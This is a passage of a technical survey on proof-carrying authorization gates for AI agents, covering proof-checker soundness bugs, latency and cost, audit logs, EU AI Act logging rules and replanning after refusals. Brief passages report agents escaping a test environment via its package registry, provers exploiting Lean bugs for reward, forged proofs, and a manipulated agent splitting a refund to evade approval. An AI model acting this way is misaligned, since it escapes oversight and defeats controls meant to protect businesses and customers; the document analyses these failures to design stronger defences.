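**A tool model can be wrong** if it describes only the tool's code. Li and colleagues consider a mail tool that sends whatever text the language model gives it. One version comes with instructions to fill in a template, and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message. Both versions have the same code, so a proof about the code is equally valid for both, and only a check on the actual message can tell them apart.

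Changing facts can affect a carried proof more than a policy check, because the proof's premises age while it is being found, whereas a policy check can read the facts at the last moment. The Airlock handles this delay through the number of control steps that each proof allows for. In both designs, the gate must also ensure that nothing relevant changes between its check and the payment.

**Reuse** defeats either kind of gate if the gate keeps no record of earlier requests. An agent may also take **a path around the gate** that nobody has thought of. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how AI agents left an isolated test environment in July 2026 through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

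### When the agent attacks the checker

Carrying proofs gives an attacker the chance to exploit bugs in the proof checker. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes as one that lets somebody prove the statement "False". Every other statement follows from "False", so an agent that could prove it could also prove any obligation the Airlock sets.

Lean's developers fixed at least five such bugs between July and September 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that exploiting the first required running a malicious program in the same process as the checker. That bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. The second bug did, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have the second bug, but the person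 who discovered it showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Using two checkers therefore helps less than it would if an attacker could fool only one at a time.

OpenAI's models found the other three. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that these bugs need specially constructed input, so they matter when proofs come from an untrusted source, but not for developers who only check their own code. An agent that has to attach proofs to its actions is an untrusted source. When a company proves properties of its own policy before deployment, as in *LEANGUARD*, the proofs come from people who have no reason to cheat.

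Errors outside the checker's core can also mislead people. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a flaw in a function that extracts parts of a text made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. Language models have already produced supposed proofs that depend on such errors, without being asked to attack anything. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a Lean bug, since repaired. It warns that models trained to produce proofs will exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

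A policy check isn't exposed to this attack because the agent sends it only a request, though a malformed request could still exploit a bug in the software that reads it. Writing proofs in a simpler logic reduces the danger, since the checker can be much smaller than Lean's. The gate can also keep evaluating whatever rules it can. If it checks the 200-euro limit itself, it will refuse a refund of 250 euros even when the agent has forged a proof.

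### Where a proof should add security

When the gate's own reasoning is faulty, for example because of an error in a large solver, a formal proof can stop a harmful action that a policy check lets through. Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make a verification tool report an incorrect program as correct. The benefit is greatest when the solver is complicated and the checker is small, and it is close to nothing when the check only compares two numbers.

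When several organizations are involved, the security benefit of proofs depends on what the gate would do without them. Suppose the carrier has authorized a depot to confirm returns, but the shop's policy check cannot interpret this delegation. If the shop refuses every refund that the depot confirms, it is safe, and proofs would only let more legitimate refunds through. But the staff may tire of the refusals and set the gate to accept any confirmation from the carrier's network. A thief who controls another depot could then confirm returns that never happened. Requiring a proof would stop the thief, who has no signed delegation from the carrier for confirming returns, and would let the shop accept the authorized depot's confirmations without such a broad exception.

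A similar problem arises when the certificates behind a request are on several servers. A gate that has to collect them may rely on old copies or give the agent a broad standing permission instead. An agent that gathers the certificates itself can show exactly which authority it has for the action. But as with PCM's messages, the agent can leave out a withdrawal of authority, so the shop needs short expiry times or a separate check for withdrawals.

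Requiring proofs can also give a company less reason to make careless exceptions to conditions the gate cannot decide, such as whether a script always finishes. Without proofs, the company might exempt scripts from this condition because the refusals get in the way, and a script that never finishes could then run.

The experiments on ECA, PACE and EffectMatch measured none of these benefits. Their gates could decide every condition from facts they had or could collect, and Li and colleagues leave durable distributed execution to future work. A matched comparison could measure these benefits only if its policy-check arm included the exceptions that a real company makes when its gate can't decide. If that arm refused every request its gate couldn't decide, a proof would appear to add no security, even if in practice it would replace a dangerous exception.

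## Latency and cost: finding, checking and reusing proofs

A proof that the carrier's depot may confirm returns is of little use if the customer has to wait ten minutes while the agent finds it. To use proofs, somebody has to write the policy in a logic, the agent has to gather the signed statements it needs and find a proof, the gate has to check the proof, and the company has to store it. Writing the policy happens once per policy, but the other steps happen with every action unless the company can reuse a proof. An ordinary policy check also needs written rules, the same facts at the gate, and space for a log, so a carried proof mainly adds the work of finding and checking it.

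### A web page in one second

In *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002) timed a working version of the system that lets students read exam answers. A proxy, a small program on the student's computer, builds the proofs, so the browser needs no changes.

| Situation | Time to fetch the page |
|---|---|
| Access control switched off | 50 ms |
| The student has a valid session identifier from an earlier proof | 175 ms |
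| New proof, with all the facts already on her computer | 600 ms |
| New page on a site she has visited before | 989 ms |
| First visit, with nothing stored on either side | 3,219 ms |

The typical case takes 989 ms and has four steps. The proxy requests the page and receives the statement it must prove (180 ms). It tries to prove this from the facts it has and fails (184 ms). It then fetches the missing rule and succeeds (295 ms), and requests the page again with the proof attached (330 ms). Gathering facts and finding the proof therefore take almost half the time. A request with a session identifier takes 175 ms, so sending and checking the proof probably accounts for about 155 of the last 330 ms.

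These times would be longer without caching. The proxy keeps the facts it has fetched, and the server stores the statements a student has proved, although it still rechecks conditions such as the time of day. Most proofs rely on the same few thousand lines of lemmas, so a proof refers to a module of lemmas by its address and a hash of its content. The server downloads and checks each module only once. The first request with a proof took 592 milliseconds, and a later one, with the module already on the server, took 330. The proxy can also predict which proof the server will require and attach it to the first request, which saves about 0.2 seconds. This is called speculative proving.

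Each link in a delegation chain adds about 0.6 seconds, because the proxy must fetch another certificate and try again after a failed attempt. If the shop's carrier delegates to a regional office, which delegates to a depot, the two links add about 1.2 seconds. The search for a proof also slows down as the proxy collects more facts. Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the delay to their general-purpose prover, which they estimate is more than ten times slower than it needs to be.

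### Checking once and issuing a capability

A one-second delay is bearable for a web page but not for a file system, where programs open thousands of files. Garg and Pfenning (2009), in *A Proof-Carrying File System*, first built a version that checked a proof at every access, which caused visible delays. Their final design, PCFS, checks each proof in advance. The user's software takes several hundred milliseconds to find a proof and gives it to a verifier, which takes tens to a few hundred milliseconds to check it. The verifier then issues a capability stating, for example, that this user may read this file, and signs it with a key shared only with the file system. At each later access the file system checks only the capability, which takes 10 to 100 microseconds if it is already in memory. If the capability must be loaded first, the total is about 145 microseconds, almost all of it spent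 on reading and parsing.

The largest proofs came from a case study on US rules for classified documents. They had up to 1,100 steps and relied on 70 certificates, and each took nearly 100 milliseconds to check. For 1,000 accesses, the two designs compare as follows:

- Checking the proof every time: 1,000 × 100 ms = 100 seconds
- Checking it once, then checking a capability 1,000 times at 50 microseconds: 0.1 s + 0.05 s = 0.15 seconds

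This leaves out the time to find the proof. If finding takes F, checking takes C, a capability check takes k, and each proof serves n actions, the average time per action is

(F + C)/n + k

With F = 300 ms, C = 100 ms and k = 0.05 ms, an action takes about 400 ms if each proof is used for one action, 40 ms if it is used for ten, and 0.45 ms if it is used for 1,000. The time per action depends far more on n, the number of actions per proof, than on the speed of the capability check.

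Unpacking, compiling and deleting the OpenSSL source code took 126 seconds under PCFS and 114 seconds under a similar file system without its checks. Much of the difference comes from creating and deleting files, because PCFS writes six default capabilities for every new file.

The capability cuts the time from 100 seconds to 0.15, and a company could get the same saving without proofs. Garg and Pfenning point out that the part of PCFS that checks capabilities works with any policy system that issues them, so a gate could evaluate an ordinary policy once and issue the same capability.

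### Reuse when every call is different

A program that reads one file 1,000 times exercises the same right each time, but the shop's support agent rarely does, because each refund has a different order number and amount. The permission to refund order 7301 must also work only once, and an agent with a budget has less left after every payment. If each proof serves a single action, the average time per action goes back to 400 milliseconds.

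Conditional capabilities are a partial answer. Some steps in a PCFS proof depend on the time of access or the state of the file system, which the verifier cannot know in advance. The verifier copies these conditions into the capability without checking them, and the file system tests them at each access. In one example, Bob's capability lets him read a file only from the start of 2008 to the end of 2009, and only while Alice owns the file and it is labeled "secret". Garg and Pfenning prove that whenever a capability's conditions hold, the original proof would also have authorized the access.

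The shop could do the same for refunds. The verifier would check once that the registry has certified the agent's key and that the policy lets the agent make refunds. It would then issue a capability for today's refunds, valid only if the amount is at most 200 euros and nobody has refunded the order before. The capability replaces lines 2 to 5 of the eight-line refund proof, which are the same for every refund. The other lines depend on the order and the amount, so the gate still makes a comparison and a look-up, which amounts to a policy check. A capability saves a lot of time if the unchanging part of the proof is long, as with 70 certificates. For the refund, it saves little more than the time needed to verify one signature, which was about 33 microseconds in Zhou's software.

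The capability also allows more than a proof for one refund does, so a malicious email could trick the agent into using it on any order. And it remains valid even if somebody withdraws a certificate it depends on. Garg and Pfenning suggest two remedies, neither of which they implemented. The gate can compare the certificates behind each capability with a list of withdrawn ones, which slows every access. Or the verifier can issue capabilities that expire quickly, so that a withdrawal takes effect after a short delay. If a capability lasts five minutes, the agent needs 96 of them in an eight-hour day. At 100 milliseconds per proof check, the checks take less than ten seconds in total.

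Rashie wants to avoid the delay by doing the slow proving while engineers configure the system, so that each trade needs only a quick check. This works for a limit on the size of a trade, where the check only compares two numbers, but not for an obligation that requires a new argument about the particular action.

With the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent can't prepare a series of proofs in advance. Airlock accepts a proof only if the agent's view of the world dates from after the agent's last call, so the agent can't prove five bookings safe and then make them one after another. The agent can still reuse lemmas and the short script that generates a proof. In the schematic travel example, the same one-line script accompanies both the request to book a hotel and the request to send the passport.

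Slow search also makes the Airlock's obligations harder to meet. Checking runs in parallel with the control routine, so the Airlock keeps monitoring the budget, but the proof must cover every control step between the agent's view and the call. If there is a control step every ten seconds and the agent takes three minutes to find a proof, the proof must cover at least 18 steps, including any price rises during that time.

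### What the current figures measure

Recent papers give times between a microsecond and two minutes, but they time different things.

| What the authors timed | Time |
|---|---|
| Rule check without memory, in the ePCA tests | 0.0011 ms |
| Capability-bound certificate, basic version: verifying a chain of signatures | 0.097 ms |
| PCAA: steps and hardware not specified | 0.35 ms |
| ePCA: the solver alone | 0.44 ms |
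| Capability-bound certificate, private version: verifying a proof that reveals only part of the certificate | 13.8 ms |
| Zero-knowledge authorization: verifying a proof, including program start-up | 309 ms |
| Zero-knowledge authorization: creating a proof, including program start-up | 414 ms |
| Language model as judge, in the ePCA tests: writing a complete answer | 15,200 ms |

Comparing PCAA's 0.35 milliseconds with ePCA's 0.44 means little, because Wang's PCAA figure involves no formal proof and Wu and colleagues timed only ePCA's solver. That solver is about 35,000 times faster than the language model that acts as judge and 400 times slower than the simple rule check.

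The basic version of Zhou's certificate shows the verifier the agent's complete list of tools. The private version lets the agent prove that it has a certain tool without showing the others, but takes 142 times as long to verify. Both take little time to verify compared with the tool call itself, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

Writing to the log is the slowest part of the basic version. In a live test with seven tool calls, it took 91 per cent of the roughly 10 milliseconds that Zhou's software spent on all its checks and records. Each log entry is small, at about 250 bytes. A policy check that keeps an equally durable log has the same delay, so the delay is not a disadvantage of proofs.

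For a zero-knowledge proof, creating the proof takes the place of finding one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández measured 62 milliseconds for computing the intermediate values and 352 milliseconds for creating the proof. All their times include starting a new program, and they warn against comparing them with times measured inside a running program. Zhou used the same proof system, Groth16, inside a running program to prove that two model outputs match. Verification took 1.28 milliseconds, which suggests that start-up accounts for most of the 309 milliseconds in the table.

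Larger statements take longer to prove. Zhou's proofs took 174 milliseconds for about 19,000 arithmetic constraints and 750 milliseconds for about 73,000. For BAID, an earlier system that proves a model's entire computation, Zhou reports about 120 seconds. An agent can save time by proving a whole plan at once. At 414 milliseconds per proof, seven separate proofs take 2.9 seconds, while a single proof takes 0.4 seconds. But something must then ensure that the agent's calls follow the plan.

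### Paying a model to write the proof

Ciliberto and colleagues do not report how long proofs take to find, so the nearest evidence comes from Lean proofs about mathematics, programs and dynamical systems (mathematical models of how something changes over time).

Some of the tasks in *LLM2Cert* (2026) closely resemble the Airlock's obligations. Language models propose a certificate for a dynamical system, and an SMT solver or Lean verifies it. In the "forward-invariance" tasks, the certificate must show that a system that starts in a permitted region never leaves it, much as an agent must show that a call keeps the clauses true. The method succeeded on 7 of 13 such tasks, and its successes took 705 seconds on average. Across all tasks, it succeeded on 81 of 105, with an average of 472 seconds and about 15,000 tokens.

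Inexpensive models can keep the cost of finding proofs low. *VERITAS* (2026) first makes one model call per theorem, then searches for proofs of the theorems still unproved. The search took 187 seconds per theorem with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 299 seconds with GPT-6 Luna, and each additional proof cost two to three cents.

Proofs about programs cost more. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), the median attempt at such a proof cost 1.17 dollars. The mean was 2.26 dollars because a few slow attempts were very expensive. Some attempts fail, so a company would pay more than this for each finished proof. The experimenters stopped attempts after one hour, or after four hours for the model Kimi. Running Lean and other tools took 20 per cent of the time for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 6 per cent for Kimi. The models' computation took most of the rest, so a faster proof checker would speed up the search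 only a little.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) explains part of the expense. A proof-writing agent repeatedly edits its proof and checks it in Lean, and the model rereads the entire conversation at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens over 20 steps, but only 55,000 over ten. Doubling the number of steps therefore almost quadruples the cost.

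The choice of prover also makes a large difference. *Magenta* (2026) compared two, Leanstral and OpenAI's Codex, on mathematical problems. Leanstral solved 42 per cent of the problems without a failed round of verification, and Codex 17 per cent. Both eventually solved the same share, but Leanstral used about 60,000 tokens and Codex about 900,000. However, Leanstral's count excludes its internal calls, which run on local hardware.

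Most proof obligations in this field, such as those for the refund and the travel bookings, are much easier than these problems. The search times in minutes and the dollar prices are a better guide to what harder obligations require, such as proving that a script always finishes.

### Which part costs most

All these delays add to the time the agent's language model takes. *Causality Laundering* (2026) puts a model call at 100 milliseconds to several seconds. Its complete policy evaluation takes under a millisecond, though only for histories of tens of tool calls. Zhou's live test took about 60 seconds for seven tool calls, or roughly 8.5 seconds each. The table below compares the main options with that figure.

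| What the gate or agent adds to each action | Added time | Relative to 8.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A policy check | 1 ms | 0.01% |
| Checking a large formal proof | 100 ms | 1.2% |
| Finding the proof with a conventional prover, as in PCFS, and checking it | 400 ms | 4.7% |
| Searching for a proof with a language model, as in *VERITAS* | 187 s | 22 times as long |

Finding the proof therefore causes most of the delay if a language model has to search for it. If a conventional prover can find it, customers would hardly notice the delay. Checking the proof adds little time in either case. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reaches the same conclusion from tests on a laptop, where the model call took far longer than Lean's check of the certificate. When the certificates are on several servers, gathering them can take longer than a conventional proof search. In the 2002 system,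 it took 0.6 seconds per link.

Writing the specification can be the largest expense. In the earlier break-even example, it cost the shop 500 euros a month. Finding proofs would cost as much at 25,000 proofs a month if each cost 2 cents, or at about 430 if each cost 1.17 euros. Garg and Pfenning's case studies suggest that writing the rules can be manageable. The rules for classified documents came to 35 formulas, and adding a new kind of condition for university course files took less than ten minutes of programming. Neither figure includes the work of deciding what the rules should be.

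### When a proof saves time

A proof cannot make a refund faster if the gate already has the facts and a simple rule to apply. The rule takes about a microsecond to evaluate, and just reading a proof takes longer.

Carrying a proof can shorten the wait when the facts it depends on are held on other servers. While the customer describes the problem, the agent can fetch the carrier's delegation and the depot's confirmation and build the proof. When the agent requests the refund, the gate can check the proof without contacting other servers. At the speed of the 2002 system, this would shorten the final step by 1.2 seconds for a proof with two links of delegation. A gate could also fetch certificates early, but it has no way to identify the customer's order until the agent makes a request.

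Attaching a proof also saves computing time if several gates have to reach the same decision. Necula and Lee's prover needed five seconds for its fastest proofs. At that speed, ten gates that each searched for the same proof would use 50 seconds of computing time in total. If the requester finds the proof once and sends it to all ten, the total is just over five seconds.

Proofs can save the most where a gate cannot decide and would otherwise refer the action to a person. In *LLM2Cert*, a proof search took eight minutes on average and succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent gets the same results, failed searches also take eight minutes, and the agent asks a supervisor only after a failure. If the supervisor takes an hour to answer, the average wait is 8 + 0.23 × 60, or about 22 minutes. But the proof can replace the supervisor only if the formal condition covers everything the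 supervisor would have considered, including whether the customer is telling the truth.

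## Audit: what a stored proof shows that a log does not

An auditor who examines the refund on order 7301 months after the payment has four questions:

- What happened, including any attempts that failed?
- Who permitted it?
- Did the permission follow from the policy in force at the time?
- Has anybody altered the record since?

The shop may have kept a plain log, which lists events and their times, or a hash-chained log, in which each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry. Or it may have kept an evidence record like PCAA's, or the eight-line formal proof.

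| Question about the refund | Plain log | Hash-chained log | Evidence record | Stored formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Yes, as far as it lists the events | Same as a plain log | Yes, if it includes the payment service's receipt | No, it covers only the permission |
| Who permitted it? | Only if it names the approver | Same as a plain log | Yes | Yes, the proof contains their signed statements |
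| Did the permission follow from the policy? | Only if it stores the policy and the inputs | Same as a plain log | Yes, by replay, if it includes the inputs | Yes, by checking the proof |
| Has anybody altered the record? | No answer | Yes, if an outsider holds a recent hash | Yes, if an outsider holds the hash or signed it | Partly: altered statements fail the check, but a deleted proof leaves no trace |

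Hash-chaining helps only with the last question. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, the log stores hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function. If somebody changes 180 euros to 80 in entry 500, that entry's hash changes and the hash stored for entry 501 no longer matches. As with PCAA's manifest, an insider could hide the change by recomputing the hashes, unless an outsider holds a recent one.

### What a record needs

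*Auditable Agents* names five properties that a record needs before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. To show what happened, the record must describe each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it and cover the surrounding steps, such as retries and approvals. It must also identify who was responsible, let an auditor determine compliance, and be protected against tampering.

The same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on the steps that came before it. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the policy.

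According to a proposition in the same paper, if deciding whether an action complied with a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". If the shop's log omits the order date, an auditor can't apply the 90-day rule to any refund, however many the log lists.

An auditor cannot reliably fill such gaps afterwards either. *Auditable Agents* describes a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents write, so that an investigator without logs can tell which agent wrote each passage. The method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly, but it cannot show whether an action complied with a policy.

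Protection against tampering is rare but adds little delay. The paper ranks this protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the earlier approaches it surveys make tampering detectable. Aegis, a gate that writes signed and hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, including the policy check.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) addresses this with a formal proof that its logging system adds exactly one entry for every decision to approve, reject or escalate an action, and leaves earlier entries unchanged. The proof holds for every correctly typed program that runs on the system, so individual actions don't need their own proofs. It covers only the system's own steps, so an administrator could still edit the stored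 file. Entries for rejected and escalated actions include an identifier and a message as a witness. This field is empty for approved actions, even though an auditor investigating a bad refund needs to explain why it was approved.

### Logging the reason for each access

Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, proposed storing a formal proof as the reason for each approval. In their design, a small trusted program called the kernel guards a resource such as a file system. To open a file, an application must give the kernel a proof that the rules permit it. The kernel then takes four steps:

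1. It writes the proof to the log.
2. It opens the file.
3. It signs a statement that it has done so, which names the file and the result.
4. It writes this statement to the log and gives the application a copy.

For the refund, the log would contain the eight-line proof, followed by the gate's signed statement that it had made the payment. An auditor could then use the log to answer the first question as well as the third, which would not be possible with the proof alone.

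The proof also helps an auditor find the cause of a bad decision. In one of the paper's examples, the rules for a file system contain a mistake: anyone who may read a file and add to its end may also overwrite it. Suppose Bob lets Alice read his price list and add to it, and Alice overwrites it. The stored proof contains Alice's request, the two permissions Bob gave her, and the rule that derived permission to overwrite from those two. The auditor can see that Bob never agreed to the overwriting and can identify the rule to delete.

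Another of their rules lets anyone who may overwrite a file also add to it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the file owners expect. An administrator can see from the logged proofs how people use the rule.

For the shop, a much simpler log would often be enough. If somebody mistypes the refund limit, the proof for an excessive refund cites the faulty limit in line 7. A log of which rule permitted the refund leads the auditor to the same line of the policy. A proof is more helpful when a permission depends on several people's statements and a chain of delegations, because it shows how these together grant the permission.

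A proof may contain irrelevant statements. Vaughan and colleagues give the example of a proof signed by two parties, B and C, whose conclusion doesn't depend on C's statement. An auditor can simplify the proof with a fixed procedure called normalization, which leaves only B's signature, so B is accountable for the request. Vaughan and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and gives the same result, so two auditors will arrive at the same set of signatures. C's unnecessary signature may also point to a problem, such as a faulty application or C having signed something improper.

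Normalizing a proof shows which statements it relied on, but there may have been other grounds for the permission. If a supervisor and the head of customer service both approved a refund, and either approval was enough, the proof may cite only one. The auditor shouldn't conclude that the other person had no part in approving the refund.

Vaughan and colleagues leave several practical problems open, including the size of the proofs and the tools administrators would need to search them. Few auditors would want to read the longest proofs in Garg and Pfenning's file system without such tools. Certificates also expire, so a proof that was valid at the time of the refund may contain a certificate that has expired by the audit. The auditor therefore needs to know when the gate checked the proof. In a follow-up paper, *AURA* (2008), Jia, Vaughan and colleagues turned the logic into a programming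 language with a prototype interpreter.

### Can a log explain why?

Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that existing logs leave "no verifiable explanation for why an action was allowed". This is true of the logs Fatmi has in mind, which record effects after an action has run. An entry such as "14:02, refund, order 7301, 180 euros" doesn't show whether a rule allowed the refund or the payment went out unchecked.

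Fatmi proposes a better log, without formal proofs. Faramesh is a gate that translates each request into a standard form and evaluates it against a policy and the current state. It then records hashes of the request, the state, and the previous record, along with the policy version, the decision, and the time. In Fatmi's example, an agent asks to send an email and the gate defers the decision to a person. Replaying the request with the same policy and state gives the same result, while a stricter policy gives a refusal.

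Fatmi also compares Faramesh with a "logging-only" system, which fails on all four properties considered because it is defined as acting only after execution. The comparison does not include a log of policy decisions, which would be a stronger alternative.

To replay a decision, the shop has to keep the state as well as its hash, because nobody can recover the order's age from a hash. Fatmi's standard test used 64 kilobytes of state. At that size, keeping a full copy for each of 10,000 refunds a month would take about 640 megabytes a month. For the refund rules, the shop could keep just the few facts they use.

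Suppose the shop's log stores these items for each request:

- the exact request: refund, order 7301, 180 euros
- version 12 of the policy, with its full text
- the facts used: the agent's identity, the order's age and the supervisor's approval
- the decision

An auditor can then run the policy check again. If the evaluator is correct, it permits an action exactly when the policy and the stored facts imply that the action is allowed. A valid stored proof also shows that they imply this. So for a refund that the gate permitted, the auditor gets the same answer to the third question from rerunning the check as from the proof.

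This works only if the stored inputs fully determine the evaluator's result. Fatmi recommends that the evaluator make no network requests during a decision and that the gate add outside information, such as approvals, to the state beforehand. The current time is also an input if any rule depends on it. If a language model judges part of a request, the log has to store its verdict, because the model may give a different one next time.

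An auditor can also use replay to answer questions that a stored proof can't. If the gate refused a request for 250 euros, replay shows that the policy did not permit it, whereas a missing or rejected proof may only mean that the agent failed to find a valid one. The shop can also replay old requests under a new policy, for example to count how many of last month's refunds a lower limit of 150 euros would have blocked. With only stored proofs, it could count the proofs that no longer hold under the new limit, but the policy might still permit some of those refunds on other grounds.

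### What the proof still adds

Replaying a decision with the gate's own program, as PCAA does, repeats any error in that program. Checking a stored proof can expose the error. A second, separately written evaluator, like the one in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, can also expose it, though its developers might make the same mistake.

A stored proof is more useful to an outsider, such as a customer's bank that wants to verify the refund decision but doesn't have the shop's policy engine. To replay the decision, the bank would need the right version of the engine with the right settings, and it would have to trust that engine. It can check a formal proof with only the policy, the proof and a small checker. The proof could also help years later, when the shop may have replaced its engine. But if the engine is publicly available and its rules are simple, the bank can easily run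 it, and the proof saves little work.

A proof may also disclose less than a replay, which requires all the facts that the evaluator reads. The refund proof contains only the request, the key certificate and the refund limit. The difference shrinks if the policy has rules that forbid actions, because the proof must then show that none of those rules applies. The shop would need a zero-knowledge proof to hide the facts that the proof relies on, such as the customer's fraud score.

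Finally, replay may fail when the original decision needed a long search, because a solver that finished in time on the shop's server may time out on the auditor's computer. If the solver also produced a proof, the auditor can check it without repeating the search.

A proof shows that the refund followed from certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions were the shop's policy on the day of the refund. A replay log has the same weakness, so with either method the auditor needs a reliable record of when each version of the policy was in force.

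None of these advantages requires the agent to carry the proof. FORGE's engine already derives each permission from recorded facts, so a similar gate could store the derivation after deciding. The auditor would get the same kind of evidence, and the agent wouldn't have to find a proof before acting.

It is not known how much any of this helps auditors in practice. The earlier break-even example assumed that a stored proof saves six minutes per dispute, and these papers contain no measured figure to replace that assumption. Vaughan and colleagues report no measurements, and Fatmi timed only the gate. *Auditable Agents* defines measures for the delay before an auditor identifies a violation and for the resources needed to verify a record, but it reports no times for human auditors and no scores for their judgements.

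### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record.

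Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum, as FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) explains. A shop that deleted its logs after six months could not use them to settle a dispute that began later.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Most systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples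 of Annex III uses. An agent that assesses credit applications belongs among them, but one that refunds ordinary purchases does not obviously do so.

A European standard will fill in some of the details. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on which events to log and how to store and protect the logs, but its table of contents lists nothing about formal proofs. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

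Articles 12 and 19 do not require formal proofs. A company may store them in addition to its logs, but a proof alone would probably not satisfy Article 12, because it shows that an action was permitted but does not record the event.

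## Replanning and fault localization after a refusal or failure

When the gate refuses a refund, the agent has to decide at once what to do next. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the Airlock returns an error message to help with this. The failed proof is meant to show which premise the agent could not establish, so that the agent can repair that step and keep the rest of its plan, and a reviewer can find the fault.

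### A refund without an approval

Under version 12 of the shop's policy, with its approval threshold of 100 euros, two assumptions replace A3 in the refund proof:

- B1: ∀o. ∀n. (n ≤ 100 ∨ (n ≤ 200 ∧ approved(o, n))) → (Support controls refund(o, n))
- B2: ∀o. ∀n. (Supervisor controls approved(o, n))

The support agent wants to refund 180 euros and has no approval. Its prover works backwards from the statement that the gate requires:

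1. refund(7301, 180) follows if Support says it and Support controls it.
2. The signed request and the key certificate establish that Support says it.
3. By B1, Support controls it if 180 ≤ 100, which is false, or if 180 ≤ 200 and approved(7301, 180) holds.
4. By B2, approved(7301, 180) follows from "Supervisor says approved(7301, 180)".
5. Nothing that the agent holds establishes this last statement, so the search stops.

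The agent can now ask the supervisor to sign approved(7301, 180) and add the signature to the proof. The rest of the argument stays as it was. How much this helps depends on what the agent would have learned from a simpler gate:

| The gate's answer | What the agent learns | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Refused" | Nothing about the cause | Guess, or hand the case to a person |
| Reason code: "approval missing" | Which condition failed | Ask a supervisor |
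| Unproved statement: Supervisor says approved(7301, 180) | Which condition failed, for which person, order and amount | Ask the supervisor to approve exactly this refund |

Here the reason code is as useful as the unproved statement, because the agent already knows the order and the amount. A policy check has to compare the amount with 100 and look for an approval anyway, so it can easily report which test failed.

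The unproved statement is more useful when a permission depends on a chain of delegations. In the chain from the carrier to a regional office to a depot, the agent may lack the carrier's certificate for the office. Its prover then stops at the unproved statement that the carrier has authorized the office. A policy engine with a fixed list of codes may report only "return not confirmed", and the agent might then ask the depot for a confirmation the agent already has.

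The gate's checker does not search for proofs, so when a proof fails, it can report only the first invalid line. If the agent sends no proof, the checker can return only the whole obligation, which the agent already knew. The agent's own prover has to find the gap, and it may stop at a true statement that it can't prove without another lemma. In that case the agent needs a better proof rather than another approval.

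The missing premise may also result from an earlier mistake. If the customer asked for 80 euros and the agent misread this as 180, the proof still stops at the missing approval. An agent that repairs only that step will ask the supervisor to approve the wrong amount. Precise refusals can also help a manipulated agent get around the policy. Once it learns that refunds up to 100 euros need no approval, it can request two refunds of 90 euros, unless the policy counts earlier refunds on the same order. Reason codes have both problems too.

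### Three deletions, one of them out of scope

Many tasks take several actions, and a refusal halfway through leaves some of them done. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* handles such sequences with a trajectory certificate, which Lean checks. For each action, people write a precondition, which must hold before the action, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Let σ₀ be the state at the start and σᵢ the state after action i. For each action, the certificate must contain proofs of three statements:

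- Preᵢ(σᵢ₋₁): the precondition holds in the state where the action starts.
- σᵢ is the result of executing action i in σᵢ₋₁.
- Postᵢ(σᵢ₋₁, σᵢ): the postcondition holds for the change from one state to the next.

Suppose an agent has to clear out old reports. It may delete a file only if the file is in the reports folder, belongs to the agent's user and is more than 30 days old. The postcondition of each deletion is that the file is gone and all others are unchanged.

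| Step | Action | Precondition | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete reports/january.csv | Holds | The file is gone |
| 2 | Delete payroll/march.csv | Fails, because the file is outside the reports folder | The deletion does not run |
| 3 | Delete reports/february.csv | Holds in the state after step 1 | The deletion can run if the agent drops step 2 |

Pre₂(σ₁) is false and therefore can't be proved, so Lean rejects any certificate for the full sequence at step 2. The paper's general remedy is to keep the largest part of an output that passes and list what was removed. Here, steps 1 and 3 pass together because step 3 can start in σ₁. If step 3 were instead an email announcing that all the files were gone, with a precondition requiring them to be gone, it would fail along with step 2. The files in this example are invented, and the paper's own agent case also uses illustrative values,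 so neither is evidence of how well partial execution works in practice.

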